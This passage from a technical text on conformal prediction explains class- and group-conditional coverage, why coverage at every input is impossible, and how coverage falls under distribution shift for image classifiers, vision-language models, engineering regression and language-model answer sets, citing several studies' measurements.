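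For example, suppose that under the LAC score the pooled threshold is 0.60, and the separate thresholds are 0.50 for benign moles and 0.90 for melanoma. The melanoma threshold is higher because the network tends to give true melanomas low softmax values. A new photograph has a softmax value of 0.80 for "benign mole" and 0.15 for "melanoma", so the scores are 0.20 and 0.85. The pooled threshold gives the set {benign mole}, while the separate thresholds give {benign mole, melanoma}.

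Every class now needs its own calibration set, which requires a lot of data. At 90% coverage, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples has an infinite threshold, so its label enters every prediction set. Even with nine examples, a class's coverage can vary widely, because the Beta distribution now applies to each class separately. With 1,000 classes and ten examples of each, about 200 classes would have coverage below 85%. With 50 examples of each, or 50,000 labelled images in total, about 110 classes still would.

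Clustered calibration, which Tiffany Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a compromise between using one threshold for all classes and a separate threshold for each. It uses part of the calibration data to group classes whose true labels have similar scores, then pools the remaining data within each cluster to compute one threshold per cluster. Pooling twenty classes with ten examples each would give 200 examples and reduce the standard deviation of coverage from 8.3 percentage points to 2.1.

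The guarantee now applies to each cluster as a whole. It holds for a single class only to the extent that its scores resemble those of the other classes in its cluster. Classes with too few examples for the method to assign to a cluster share one fallback threshold, so the rarest classes have the weakest guarantee.

A designer can also set a separate threshold for each group of inputs, such as women under 40 or patients at one clinic. This is simpler than setting one for each class, because a new patient's group is known before the prediction is made, so the system can look up the threshold for that group.

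### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Smaller groups give a patient a more relevant promise, and the natural end point is a group of one. Formally, a method would have coverage at every input, also called conditional coverage, if

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and almost every input x, where C(X) is the prediction set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the stated range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it was right often enough for the others.

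Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, had already proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input. The argument assumes that the inputs vary continuously, so that no calibration example falls exactly on x. We can then change the data in a tiny region around x so that the outcome there is always some arbitrary value y. If the region is small enough, all n examples will almost certainly miss it, and the method will return the same set at x as before. But the guarantee must also hold for the changed data, so the set at x must contain y with a probability of at least 90%. Since y was arbitrary, the set must contain each possible value with at least that probability.

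For a numerical outcome, the range must therefore be infinitely long on average. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, each label must be in the set 90% of the time, so the set holds at least 900 labels on average. A score made of random noise does equally well. One method that meets the requirement ignores the data, returning every label nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

The proof works only without any limit on how abruptly the outcome can change between neighbouring inputs. If the outcome changes smoothly, nearby examples are informative about x, and some methods' coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption about the data and no longer holds exactly for a finite sample.

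Methods such as APS give harder inputs larger sets, so readers can easily assume that the stated coverage applies to each individual. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Jessica Hullman cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presented conformal prediction as a source of personalised uncertainty. She replies that a set can draw on a patient's data without having 90% coverage for that patient.

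Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee of 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to get this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at the error level αδ. If a group with share δ had an error rate above α, its errors alone would exceed αδ of all cases, which would violate the overall guarantee. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, this means running the method at 99.5% coverage, which usually makes the intervals very wide.

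Their main theorem states that no method can do substantially better. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest average length that intervals with marginal coverage 1 − a could have if the distribution were known. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that keeps the promise has an average length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1, this is the length of the crude solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a variant that uses an even higher level, 1 − cαδ, but randomly replaces some of its intervals with empty sets, which is little or no better for the patient.

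The reason is that "every group" includes very strange groups. When no input occurs twice, a finite sample cannot distinguish an outcome that varies at random from one that follows an extremely irregular rule. Under such a rule, the input determines whether a given interval will miss the outcome, so the inputs whose intervals miss form a group. If this group made up more than αδ of the population, one could add other inputs until it reached the share δ, and its error rate would still be above α.

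### What a weaker promise can achieve

The designer can name in advance the groups in which coverage should hold, because no patient needs coverage in a group assembled from the system's own mistakes. Barber and colleagues show that useful sets are then possible, provided the family of groups is simple. Their method computes a threshold for each sufficiently large group, then gives each input the highest threshold among the groups it belongs to.

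The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of groups can divide in every possible way into members and non-members. With n labelled examples, the method gives nearly the best possible intervals when the VC dimension is well below δn/log n and the noise is well behaved. Once the VC dimension reaches about 2n, conformal methods can again do no better than the crude solution. A dozen named patient groups are few enough to avoid this problem. The family of all balls, where a group consists of the inputs within some distance of a centre, has a VC dimension one more than the number of input variables. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of these variables, so 70,000 labelled photographs would not be enough to promise coverage in every ball of similar images without falling back on the crude solution.

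Taking the highest threshold makes prediction sets larger than necessary when groups overlap. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès instead let the threshold be a function h(x) of the input, which they fit to the scores with the quantile loss used in conformalised quantile regression. If h(x) has one adjustable number for each group, the best fit balances the errors within every group at once, even when one patient belongs to several. They include the new input in the fit, as in full conformal prediction, so that it is treated the same way as the calibration inputs. With a small amount of randomisation, coverage is then exactly 1 − α in every named group. The method requires solving an optimisation problem for every new input.

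Duchi analyses the less computationally demanding version, which fits h(x) once on the calibration data. With d adjustable numbers and n calibration examples, its coverage can fall short by an amount that grows with √(d/n), compared with d/n for the full version. Ignoring constants, ten groups (d = 10) and 1,000 examples give 0.1 for this version and 0.01 for the full one. The shortfall for a group also grows as the group gets rarer.

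Duchi compared both versions with a single threshold on CIFAR-100, using 10,000 calibration images and a threshold function with ten random combinations of the network's features. The groups were the top and bottom fifth of the test images along each combination. Both versions stayed near 90% coverage across the groups, while coverage with a single threshold varied substantially more. Overall, the full version's coverage was slightly above 90%. The other version's was slightly below, but it ran about 8,000 times faster. The test was small and exploratory, and the groups came from the same combinations of features that the threshold function used, so it doesn't show what happens to groups that nobody thought to include.

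In 2025, Konstantina Bairaktari and colleagues introduced Kandinsky conformal prediction, which extends the approach to groups that depend on both the input and the label, such as melanomas in patients with dark skin. The groups may overlap, and a case may belong only partly to a group. The method is named after Wassily Kandinsky, whose paintings have layered shapes, in contrast to the separate cells in Mondrian's.

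### Is an average worth having?

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned on his blog whether marginal guarantees are useful for decisions. Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* presents Recht's argument and responds to it. Recht first argues that a decision maker wants to know about the case at hand, and that relying on the guarantee for this confuses the probability that the algorithm is right with the probability that this prediction is right. Guaranteed coverage at every input would address this, but it is impossible without assumptions, and firm statements about a single threshold require a lot of calibration data.

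Recht also objects that researchers in this area value the guarantee and neglect the width of the sets. Two data points are enough for 95% coverage, because the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every possible output.

Recht also argues that decisions based on predictions often change the data that follow, which breaks exchangeability. He adds that people can often correct a bad decision later. In that case, he writes, "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong". He argues that single predictions followed by corrections then come close to the best possible decisions.

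Hullman accepts the statistical limitations but not the conclusion. No method captures all uncertainty, so a method's value depends on how people use it and what they would have without it. Her example is a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions with help from a neural network that the hospital doesn't trust to work alone. The doctor could see the network's top answer or its top five, but neither comes with a guarantee, and a list of fixed length doesn't show how hard the case is. A prediction set varies in length and has a guarantee that holds at least on average, which calibration by class can strengthen. It might remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis they would have missed, even if they could have changed the treatment later, but it might also distract them with irrelevant diagnoses.

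The argument from correction is the weakest part of Recht's case because it holds only where mistakes are easy to undo. The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying to Hullman, added that single predictions can leave out information needed for a decision. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, reporting only that the candidate will lose would be a serious mistake.

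Recht's complaint about averages is harder to answer. Hullman's reply largely shifts the question from what the guarantee means to whether the sets help people, and the first experiment from her own laboratory gave limited support for the view that they do. In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), she reports that participants labelled images with the help of the network's top answer, its top ten, or a 95% prediction set. On images from the familiar distribution, the sets offered little advantage over the other two displays and lowered accuracy for some types of image. They averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones, which supports Recht's point about width. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), by Hullman, Wu and colleagues, describes the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals as "murky".

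## How coverage falls when deployment data change

The uneven coverage described so far can occur even when deployment data match the calibration data and average coverage is on target. When the data change, average coverage can fall too. The size of the drop depends on how the change affects the true labels' scores.

### The loss at a fixed threshold

The coverage of a threshold q̂ is F(q̂), the probability that the true label scores at most q̂. If F_cal is this function for cases like those in the calibration set, and F_dep the same function for cases in deployment, then

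coverage loss = F_cal(q̂) − F_dep(q̂).

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the absolute value of this difference, so a rise in coverage also counts as a gap.

A change in the data affects coverage only if it moves the scores of true labels across the threshold q̂. Suppose q̂ is 0.83 and a new camera blurs the pictures. Pictures whose true labels now score 0.30 instead of 0.10 are still covered, but those whose true labels go from 0.75 to 0.95 become misses.

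The total variation distance between two distributions, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The true label scores at most q̂" is one such event, so the coverage loss cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two score distributions:

F_cal(q̂) − F_dep(q̂) ≤ d_TV(calibration scores, deployment scores).

This bound holds for every threshold, but it can greatly overstate the loss of coverage. If 60% of the scores moved from around 0.10 to around 0.30, and no other scores lay in either range, the distance would be 0.6, but a threshold above both ranges would give the same coverage as before.

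Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound, which also applies when the calibration examples differ among themselves, as they do when data drift over time. Let R be the list of n + 1 true-label scores, with the new case last, and let Rⁱ be the list after the new case and calibration example i have swapped places. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d_TV(R, R¹) + … + d_TV(R, Rⁿ)] / (n + 1).

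For split conformal prediction, the proof extends the rank argument. A score counts as high if it is not among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores, where k is the rank that sets the threshold. At most a share α of the positions in any list can hold high scores, and the prediction set misses the truth exactly when the last position in R holds one. The list Rⁱ has the new case's score at position i, so the probability of a miss equals the probability that position i is high in Rⁱ. This is within d_TV(R, Rⁱ) of the probability that position i is high in R. Averaged over all positions, the probability for R is at most α, and the average of the distances gives the second term of the bound.

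If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change their joint distribution, so all the distances are zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the examples are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between example i and the new case. If that total variation distance grows by at most 0.0001 with each step back in time, the bound limits the loss of coverage to five percentage points with 500 calibration examples.

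Such a bound can rarely be computed in practice. It depends on the scores of true labels in deployment, so it requires deployment labels, and anyone with enough of those could measure coverage directly. Comparing the raw inputs instead usually gives too loose a bound for images, because the distributions of two collections of photographs can be almost completely different while their scores barely differ. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a bound that needs only unlabelled deployment data. It places the unknown score distribution between a lower and an upper distribution, but these can be far apart when nothing is known about the shift.

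Barber and colleagues recommend relying on their result only when there is some prior reason to expect small or gradual change. They leave open whether a user could tell from the data that coverage has probably held. Users also don't know in advance whether coverage will fall or rise, since it falls if outcomes become noisier than they were during calibration and rises if they become less noisy. The loss is additive, so it matters more when nominal coverage is high. Losing two points raises the error rate from 10% to 12% at 90% nominal coverage, but triples it from 1% to 3% at 99%.

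One study of Australian electricity records shows the effect of gradual drift. Its predictor of power transfers between two states was updated as data arrived over two and a half years. At 90% nominal coverage, realised coverage was 85.2%, because transfers were noisier in the middle of the period than at the start. Shuffling the same records into random order, which restores exchangeability, raised realised coverage to 89.9%.

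### Measurements on altered versions of ImageNet

Researchers can measure the loss of coverage for image networks directly with labelled variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassifies them. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as noise and blur to the original images at five levels of severity.

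Kasa and Taylor made the first broad comparison on these variants in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023). *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) had earlier reported 64% coverage for APS on ImageNet-Sketch. Kasa and Taylor tested two ResNets, two Vision Transformers (ViT) and two DeiTs, which are transformers trained only on ImageNet. They computed each threshold from half of the ImageNet validation images and kept it fixed. The table shows their results for the most accurate network, ViT-B, at 90% nominal coverage, with average set sizes in brackets. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over the five levels.

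| Test images | Accuracy | LAC coverage | APS coverage | RAPS coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 84.6% | 90.0% (1.19) | 90.0% (4.64) | 89.9% (1.54) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.0% | 80.5% (1.22) | 87.7% (9.10) | 84.3% (1.89) |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8% | 58.1% (0.95) | 83.6% (27.5) | 67.9% (3.20) |
| ImageNet-A | 43.1% | 48.6% (1.20) | 80.3% (16.4) | 63.6% (3.13) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 79.3% | 85.6% (1.22) | 89.9% (8.26) | 87.8% (1.78) |
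| ImageNet-C, contrast | 65.1% | 68.2% (1.04) | 91.3% (82.5) | 79.4% (3.20) |

The ImageNet-V2 result is perhaps the most worrying, because the dataset's makers tried to reproduce the original data as closely as they could. Even so, LAC's prediction sets omitted the true label almost twice as often as their nominal coverage allows.

Coverage fell as corruption became more severe. When contrast was changed, ViT-B's LAC coverage was 85.3% at the mildest level, 80.1% at the third and 28.0% at the fifth. ResNet-50's fell from 80.8% to 7.3% over the same range. Changes in brightness reduced coverage much less, and ViT-B still had 82.2% coverage at the strongest level. More accurate networks generally kept more of their coverage. Coverage was lowest for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, at 2.9% with LAC and 20.3% with APS, but this test is unfair to ResNet-50 because the dataset consists of images that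 this kind of network gets wrong.

Conformal training, which teaches a network to produce small prediction sets, did not protect coverage when the data changed. Kasa and Taylor compared a conformally trained network with an ordinary one at 99% nominal coverage. The conformally trained network produced smaller sets, but on ImageNet-V2 both networks had about 97% coverage, an error rate of about 3% instead of the permitted 1%.

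### Vision-language models under the same shifts

The networks in that comparison learned from ImageNet's training images. Many newer systems use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify an image without task-specific training by comparing it with a written description of each label. Their training data are much broader, so they might handle sketches or cartoons better.

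Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three vision-language models of similar size, CLIP, its open counterpart OpenCLIP, and SigLIP. They calibrated each model on half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 90% nominal coverage, then applied the fixed thresholds to the altered datasets, repeating this over ten random splits. SigLIP scores each label separately, and its scores don't sum to a fixed total, so they converted the scores to softmax values before using APS. Without this step, SigLIP's APS sets on the sketches contained an average of 940 of the 1,000 labels.

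The table gives APS coverage, with average set sizes in brackets where Sharma and Dutta report them. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they calibrated and tested on only the 200 classes those datasets contain, so those set sizes are not comparable with the others.

| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | about 90% (11.5) | about 90% (5.5) | about 90% (5.0) |
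| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% (15.8) | 87.1% (7.4) | 87.7% (7.2) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% (26.7) | 86.0% (14.1) | 86.4% (9.3) |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% (5.9) | 87.5% (2.7) | 90.5% (2.7) |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

Average coverage stayed fairly high on every dataset except ImageNet-A, but how high depended on the score. LAC coverage was 77–84% on the sketches and 29–45% on ImageNet-A. Averaged over the three models and four altered datasets, LAC had 70% coverage with an average set size of 2.0, RAPS had 82% with 4.3, and APS had 84% with 9.6.

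APS coverage under corruption also differed between the models. Averaged over noise, blur and JPEG compression at the strongest level, it was 86.6% for CLIP, 75.6% for OpenCLIP and 70.0% for SigLIP. With the strongest noise, SigLIP's coverage was only 53%, even though the three models' average set sizes had grown to between 146 and 271 labels.

### Why larger sets still miss

The size of the sets can vary even when the threshold is fixed. With an APS threshold of 0.93, the image used earlier to compare the scores, whose top label had a softmax value of 0.55, gets three labels. A blurred image with flatter softmax values, such as 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and so on, gets seven.

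This growth in set size protects coverage only if the softmax values flatten as fast as the true label falls in the ranking. The set of seven labels still contains the true label if blur moves it to fifth place, but not if blur moves it to twelfth. The network might also remain confident and assign 0.92 to a wrong label, in which case the set would contain only that label.

In Sharma and Dutta's test on blurred photographs of cars, CLIP's APS sets grew enough to keep average coverage at about 90% through the fourth level of blur, but not at the fifth. From the first level to the fourth, CLIP's accuracy fell from 62% to 42% and its sets grew from 3.8 labels to 13.2. At the fifth level, accuracy fell to 31% and coverage dropped to 85.7%, even though the sets grew to 24.8 labels. CLIP's softmax values are flatter than those of the other two models, even on ordinary ImageNet images. This makes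 its sets two to three times as large as theirs and probably helps to explain its better coverage under corruption.

LAC sets have much less room to grow. If a label needs a softmax value of at least 0.20 to enter a set, no set can hold more than five labels, and a flatter softmax distribution can leave every label below the cut-off. LAC sets can therefore shrink as images get harder. For ViT-B, average set size fell from 1.19 on ImageNet to 0.95 on ImageNet-R, so at least 5% of the ImageNet-R sets were empty. RAPS falls in between because of its rank penalty.

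This explains why, in Fillioux and colleagues' tests on altered versions of ImageNet, APS nearly kept its average coverage by returning much larger sets, while LAC and RAPS lost coverage. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* also reports that scores with smaller sets tend to lose more coverage. A designer who picks the score with the smallest sets on calibration data may therefore be picking the one that loses the most coverage when the data change.

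The list of possible labels can also change after calibration, since users of vision-language models can add labels by naming them. Sharma and Dutta calibrated with 250 labels and then added 750 that were never correct. LAC coverage fell from 90% to about 79%, because the new labels took some of the softmax probability from the true labels and pushed some of them below the cut-off. APS coverage fell by at most 3.7 points, because most of the added labels ranked below the true one and the sum of probabilities down to the true label hardly changed.

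A large set is still a useful warning that it may not contain the true label. On the sketches, sets with more than 100 labels contained the true label only 59–85% of the time, depending on the model. Sharma and Dutta also tested using set size to decide when a model should abstain.

### Classes that lose nearly all coverage

Coverage on ImageNet-Sketch averaged 86%, but each of the three models had at least one class for which no prediction set contained the true label.

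Sharma and Dutta estimated how low a class's measured coverage could fall by chance. They simulated a predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class, measured it on the same number of images (about 50 per class), and recorded the coverage of its worst class. In 97.5% of the simulations, no class fell below 70%, so they took 70% as the lower limit of sampling noise. On the real sketches, 10–12% of classes fell below 70%, and the fifth percentile of class coverage was only 52–57%.

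The finding that 41–44% of classes had coverage below 90% is much weaker evidence. With 50 images per class, about 38% of classes would measure below 90% by chance even if all of them had exactly 90% coverage. The loss of coverage was concentrated in roughly a tenth of the classes. It was milder on ImageNet-R, where 1–7% of classes fell below the corresponding floor.

Classes in which the model was more accurate on the sketches tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. In the classes that lost their coverage, the true label typically ranked between fifth and ninth, compared with first in the others. The prediction set contained the true label 97–99% of the time when the model's top answer was right, but 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. CLIP was right on 48% of the sketches, so its average coverage was roughly 0.48 × 0.98 + 0.52 × 0.75, or 86%. Correctly classified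 sketches raise coverage, and a class that CLIP nearly always gets wrong has very few of them.

Even without distribution shift, coverage can be much lower in some classes than on average. On Stanford Cars, which contains images of 196 car models, CLIP had 90% average coverage but only 18% in its worst class. Shift can also create low-coverage classes where there were almost none. On Food-101, which contains photographs of 101 dishes, almost no class was below the noise floor for any model before the images were altered. After heavy blurring, 52% of classes were below it for OpenCLIP and 18% for SigLIP, while nearly all classes stayed above it for CLIP because its scores were flatter.

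The ImageNet data gave little help in identifying the vulnerable classes before deployment. Sharma and Dutta checked whether a class's coverage, accuracy, average confidence or average true-label probability on ImageNet predicted its coverage on the sketches, and found rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.19. They tested each measure separately, so a combination might do better. Unlabelled deployment images don't readily reveal the failing classes either, because a designer can see the model's predictions but not the true labels.

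Larger models were more accurate but did not fix the loss of coverage. Between the smallest and largest versions, accuracy on the sketches rose from 48% to 61% for CLIP and from 66% to 73% for SigLIP. Average coverage stayed between 85% and 87%, and 10–13% of classes remained below the floor. Changing the training data did not help either. Of six models trained on different collections, DFN had the smallest prediction sets on the sketches but the most classes below the floor, at 14.5%.

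On ImageNet-A, by contrast, average coverage rose with model size, from 74% to 88% for SigLIP and from 82% to 87% for CLIP. The median APS score of the true label was much higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but this gap was smaller for larger models. Among nine models, those with larger gaps always had lower coverage. This pattern illustrates the coverage-loss formula, but the gap can't be used to forecast coverage because measuring it requires the true labels.

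### What the tested repairs recovered

Setting a separate threshold for each class, the usual remedy for uneven coverage, raised APS coverage in the worst class from about 20% to 52–55% on ordinary ImageNet images but left it at zero on the sketches. The thresholds that classes needed on ImageNet were almost unrelated to those they needed on the sketches, with rank correlations of 0.09–0.20. Clustered calibration, which pools similar classes, failed for the same reason.

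The most promising repair was Conf-OT, from *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025). It is designed for models such as CLIP and uses unlabelled deployment images in three steps.

1. Put the model's similarity scores for all calibration and deployment images in one table, with a row for each label and a column for each image.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that favour high similarity. Every image must receive the same total weight, and every label's total must match its frequency in the calibration set. An algorithm called Sinkhorn does this by rescaling rows and columns in turn.
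3. Use the weights in place of softmax values, and calibrate as usual.

If a model labels too many images "dog", the second step lowers the weight of "dog" for all of them. "OT" stands for optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one distribution to another. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues designed the method for cases where calibration and deployment data are exchangeable with each other but differ from the model's training data. In those cases, it made prediction sets up to 20% smaller while keeping their coverage.

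Sharma and Dutta used it outside that setting. The table shows their results for CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch with APS.

| Method | Deployment data used | Average coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold from ImageNet | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds from ImageNet | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered thresholds from ImageNet | none | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
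| Conf-OT | unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from sketches | labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT restored average coverage almost completely with hardly any increase in set size, and it nearly halved the average shortfall across classes. But coverage for the worst class stayed at or near zero with every setting tested, and with the original developers' code for the Sinkhorn step. The test favoured the method in one respect, because classes are about equally common in ImageNet and in the sketches. If class frequencies differed between calibration and deployment, the second step would push the weights towards the wrong totals.

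Another approach treated the model's top answer on each sketch as the true label and computed class thresholds from those labels. Coverage became much worse, averaging 61–71%, because the top answers are wrong in exactly the classes that need correction. Raising the nominal coverage to 99.9% didn't solve the problem either. CLIP's sets then averaged 453 labels, and coverage in the worst class was still only 31%.

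Calibrating on harder data can protect average coverage. Thresholds computed on the sketches gave 91–92% coverage on ImageNet-V2, while thresholds from ImageNet-V2 gave only 88–89% on the sketches. The designer must know in advance which data are harder and have labels for them.

Only labelled sketches substantially raised coverage for the worst class. The 75% in the table may understate the improvement, since even if all 1,000 classes had exactly 90% coverage, the lowest measured coverage would be about 74% by chance with 50 test images per class. The number of labels needed is a bigger obstacle. With 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class still had only 50–55% coverage.

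### The same pattern in numerical prediction

Engineers often use models outside the range of their training data, for example to estimate the strength of old concrete from tests on young concrete. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods of producing prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets at 95% nominal coverage.

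They tested each method at three levels of shift. The first was a random split, with no shift. In the second, soft shift, high values of one physical variable, such as age or temperature, were more common in deployment, but the ranges still overlapped. The third, hard shift, took two forms. In five datasets, every deployment case lay beyond the range of the calibration data. For example, calibration used a power plant's cooler hours and deployment used its hottest. In the other two datasets, the inputs looked similar but their relation to the outcome changed, because an engine developed a new kind of fault or because the season changed from autumn to winter for an air-quality sensor.

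The table shows average coverage over the seven datasets for four of the methods. The first three are conformal, and the last is a deep ensemble, a group of five networks whose interval widens where their predictions differ.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
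| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |

As with the sketches, moderate shift lowered average coverage only to a limited extent, but lowered it more for particular groups. Under hard shift, coverage fell much further, averaging 40–75% across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, and no method was consistently best. The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble deployment data. Its coverage was 88% where it gave a finite interval, but it did so for only 15% of cases.

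Coverage fell most where prediction errors grew, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the increase in error and the loss of coverage. As with images, this happens because the calibration step sets a margin from past errors, and that margin is too small when errors grow unless the model itself widens its intervals.

Models differ greatly in whether their intervals widen for data unlike their training data. Two of the conformal methods used decision trees, which predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. In one dataset, the task was to predict the heating needs of buildings with 40% glazing from data on buildings with up to 25%. The tree-based intervals stayed near the values for 25% glazing, and their coverage was 2–4%. A Gaussian process becomes less certain with distance from its training data, so its intervals can be too wide. On a ship-engine dataset, one version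 covered every case with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

The deep ensemble behaved most like APS sets. Its intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a typical rank correlation of 0.65, but they did not widen enough, and coverage was 60%. This benchmark used small networks and at most 3,000 training examples per dataset, so its exact figures may not apply to large models.

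Tuning on the original data did not reliably improve the intervals under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues found that settings which improved the intervals on held-out calibration-period data also tended to improve them under soft shift, but the correlation with improvement under hard shift was only 0.04. Coverage may also fall with little warning. On the air-quality sensor data, conformalised quantile regression had at least 93% coverage on held-out hours from before December, then 86–93% in each month from December to March.

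They also found that coverage fell when they split the data between training and calibration by measurement instead of by engine. Their jet-engine dataset contains many measurements from each engine, so a random split of measurements put the same engines in both sets, and the model's errors on the calibration data were too small. Coverage on new engines of the same kind was 2–6 points lower than with calibration on whole engines left out of training, and up to 12 points lower in the worst band of remaining engine life.

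## Prediction sets from language models

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list of labels or predict a number. A language model writes text, and there are too many possible texts to score them all. Researchers get around this in three ways, each of which gives "covered" a different meaning. They restrict the model to a few listed answers, sample answers and collect them in a set, or delete the doubtful parts of a single answer.

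### Multiple-choice questions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a logit for every possible next token. After a multiple-choice question, a program can read the logits of the option letters and apply softmax to only those. This gives each option a probability, so LAC, APS and the threshold work as they do for images. A question is covered when its prediction set contains the correct option.

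Suppose the logits of options A to D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and B is correct. The softmax values are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so B has a LAC score of about 0.78. With a threshold of 0.80, the set is {A, B} and the question is covered.

As with images, a weak model makes the sets larger without lowering coverage. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings for two models, Qwen and Jais. At 90% nominal coverage, Qwen's sets held on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, while Jais's held 86% and 89%. Randomly chosen sets would need to hold 90% of the options to reach that coverage, so Jais's sets were hardly better than chance.

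### Sampling until the set is good enough

An open-ended question has no list of options, but a program can ask the model for several answers. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) turned this approach into a procedure with a coverage guarantee.

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Discard it if it is too similar to a response already in the set, or if its estimated quality is too low. Otherwise add it.
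3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or when the sampling budget runs out. If neither has happened, return to step 1.

A prompt is covered when the set contains at least one acceptable response. The other responses may all be wrong.

The three cut-offs (for similarity, quality and confidence) have to be set from calibration data because the probability p that a sample is acceptable is unknown and varies between prompts. If p were known and samples were independent, the number of samples needed could be calculated directly. With p = 0.3, for example, seven samples would all fail about 8% of the time, so seven would be enough for 90% coverage.

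The rank argument sets only one threshold, so Quach and colleagues test, for each combination of cut-offs, the hypothesis that it misses more than 10% of prompts. With 100 calibration prompts and a true miss rate of 10%, four or fewer misses would occur 2.4% of the time, and five or fewer 5.8% of the time. At the 5% level, a single combination therefore passes if it misses at most four prompts. Trying many combinations requires a stricter test. The procedure then picks a passing combination that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

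The resulting guarantee concerns the one calibration set the designer has. With a probability of at least 95% over the choice of that set, coverage for new prompts is at least 90%. The guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution.

The meaning of the coverage figure also depends on how responses are judged acceptable. The experiments always used an automatic check. A chest X-ray report was acceptable if a program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report. A news summary needed enough word overlap with a human summary, and a trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly. Coverage of 90% therefore means that 90% of the sets contained a response that passed the check. Whether that response was actually acceptable depends on how accurate the check is.

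On all three tasks, the average miss rate stayed within the limit. Quach and colleagues also compared scores based on the model's probabilities with a count of the samples taken. On trivia questions, the probability-based scores gave sets less than half as large as counting did, averaged over the error rates tested. For the longer texts, counting gave sets of similar size but wasted more samples.

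### Answers the model never produces

A prediction set built from sampled answers can contain only answers the model produced, even with an infinite threshold, which would admit every label on a fixed list. If none of 20 samples is acceptable, no threshold can produce a set that covers the question.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) give a calibration question an infinite score if none of its samples is acceptable. The share of such questions then determines the minimum error rate. If 24 of 200 calibration questions have no acceptable sample, the minimum is about 12%, so 90% coverage cannot be promised without more samples or a better model.

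Dropping those questions from the calibration set would only hide the problem. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calibrates on the remaining questions, but limits its guarantee to questions for which the samples include the reference answer. If 85% of questions meet that condition, a 90% guarantee on them ensures only about 77% coverage overall. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) instead guarantees coverage only for error rates above the floor.

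### Deleting doubtful claims

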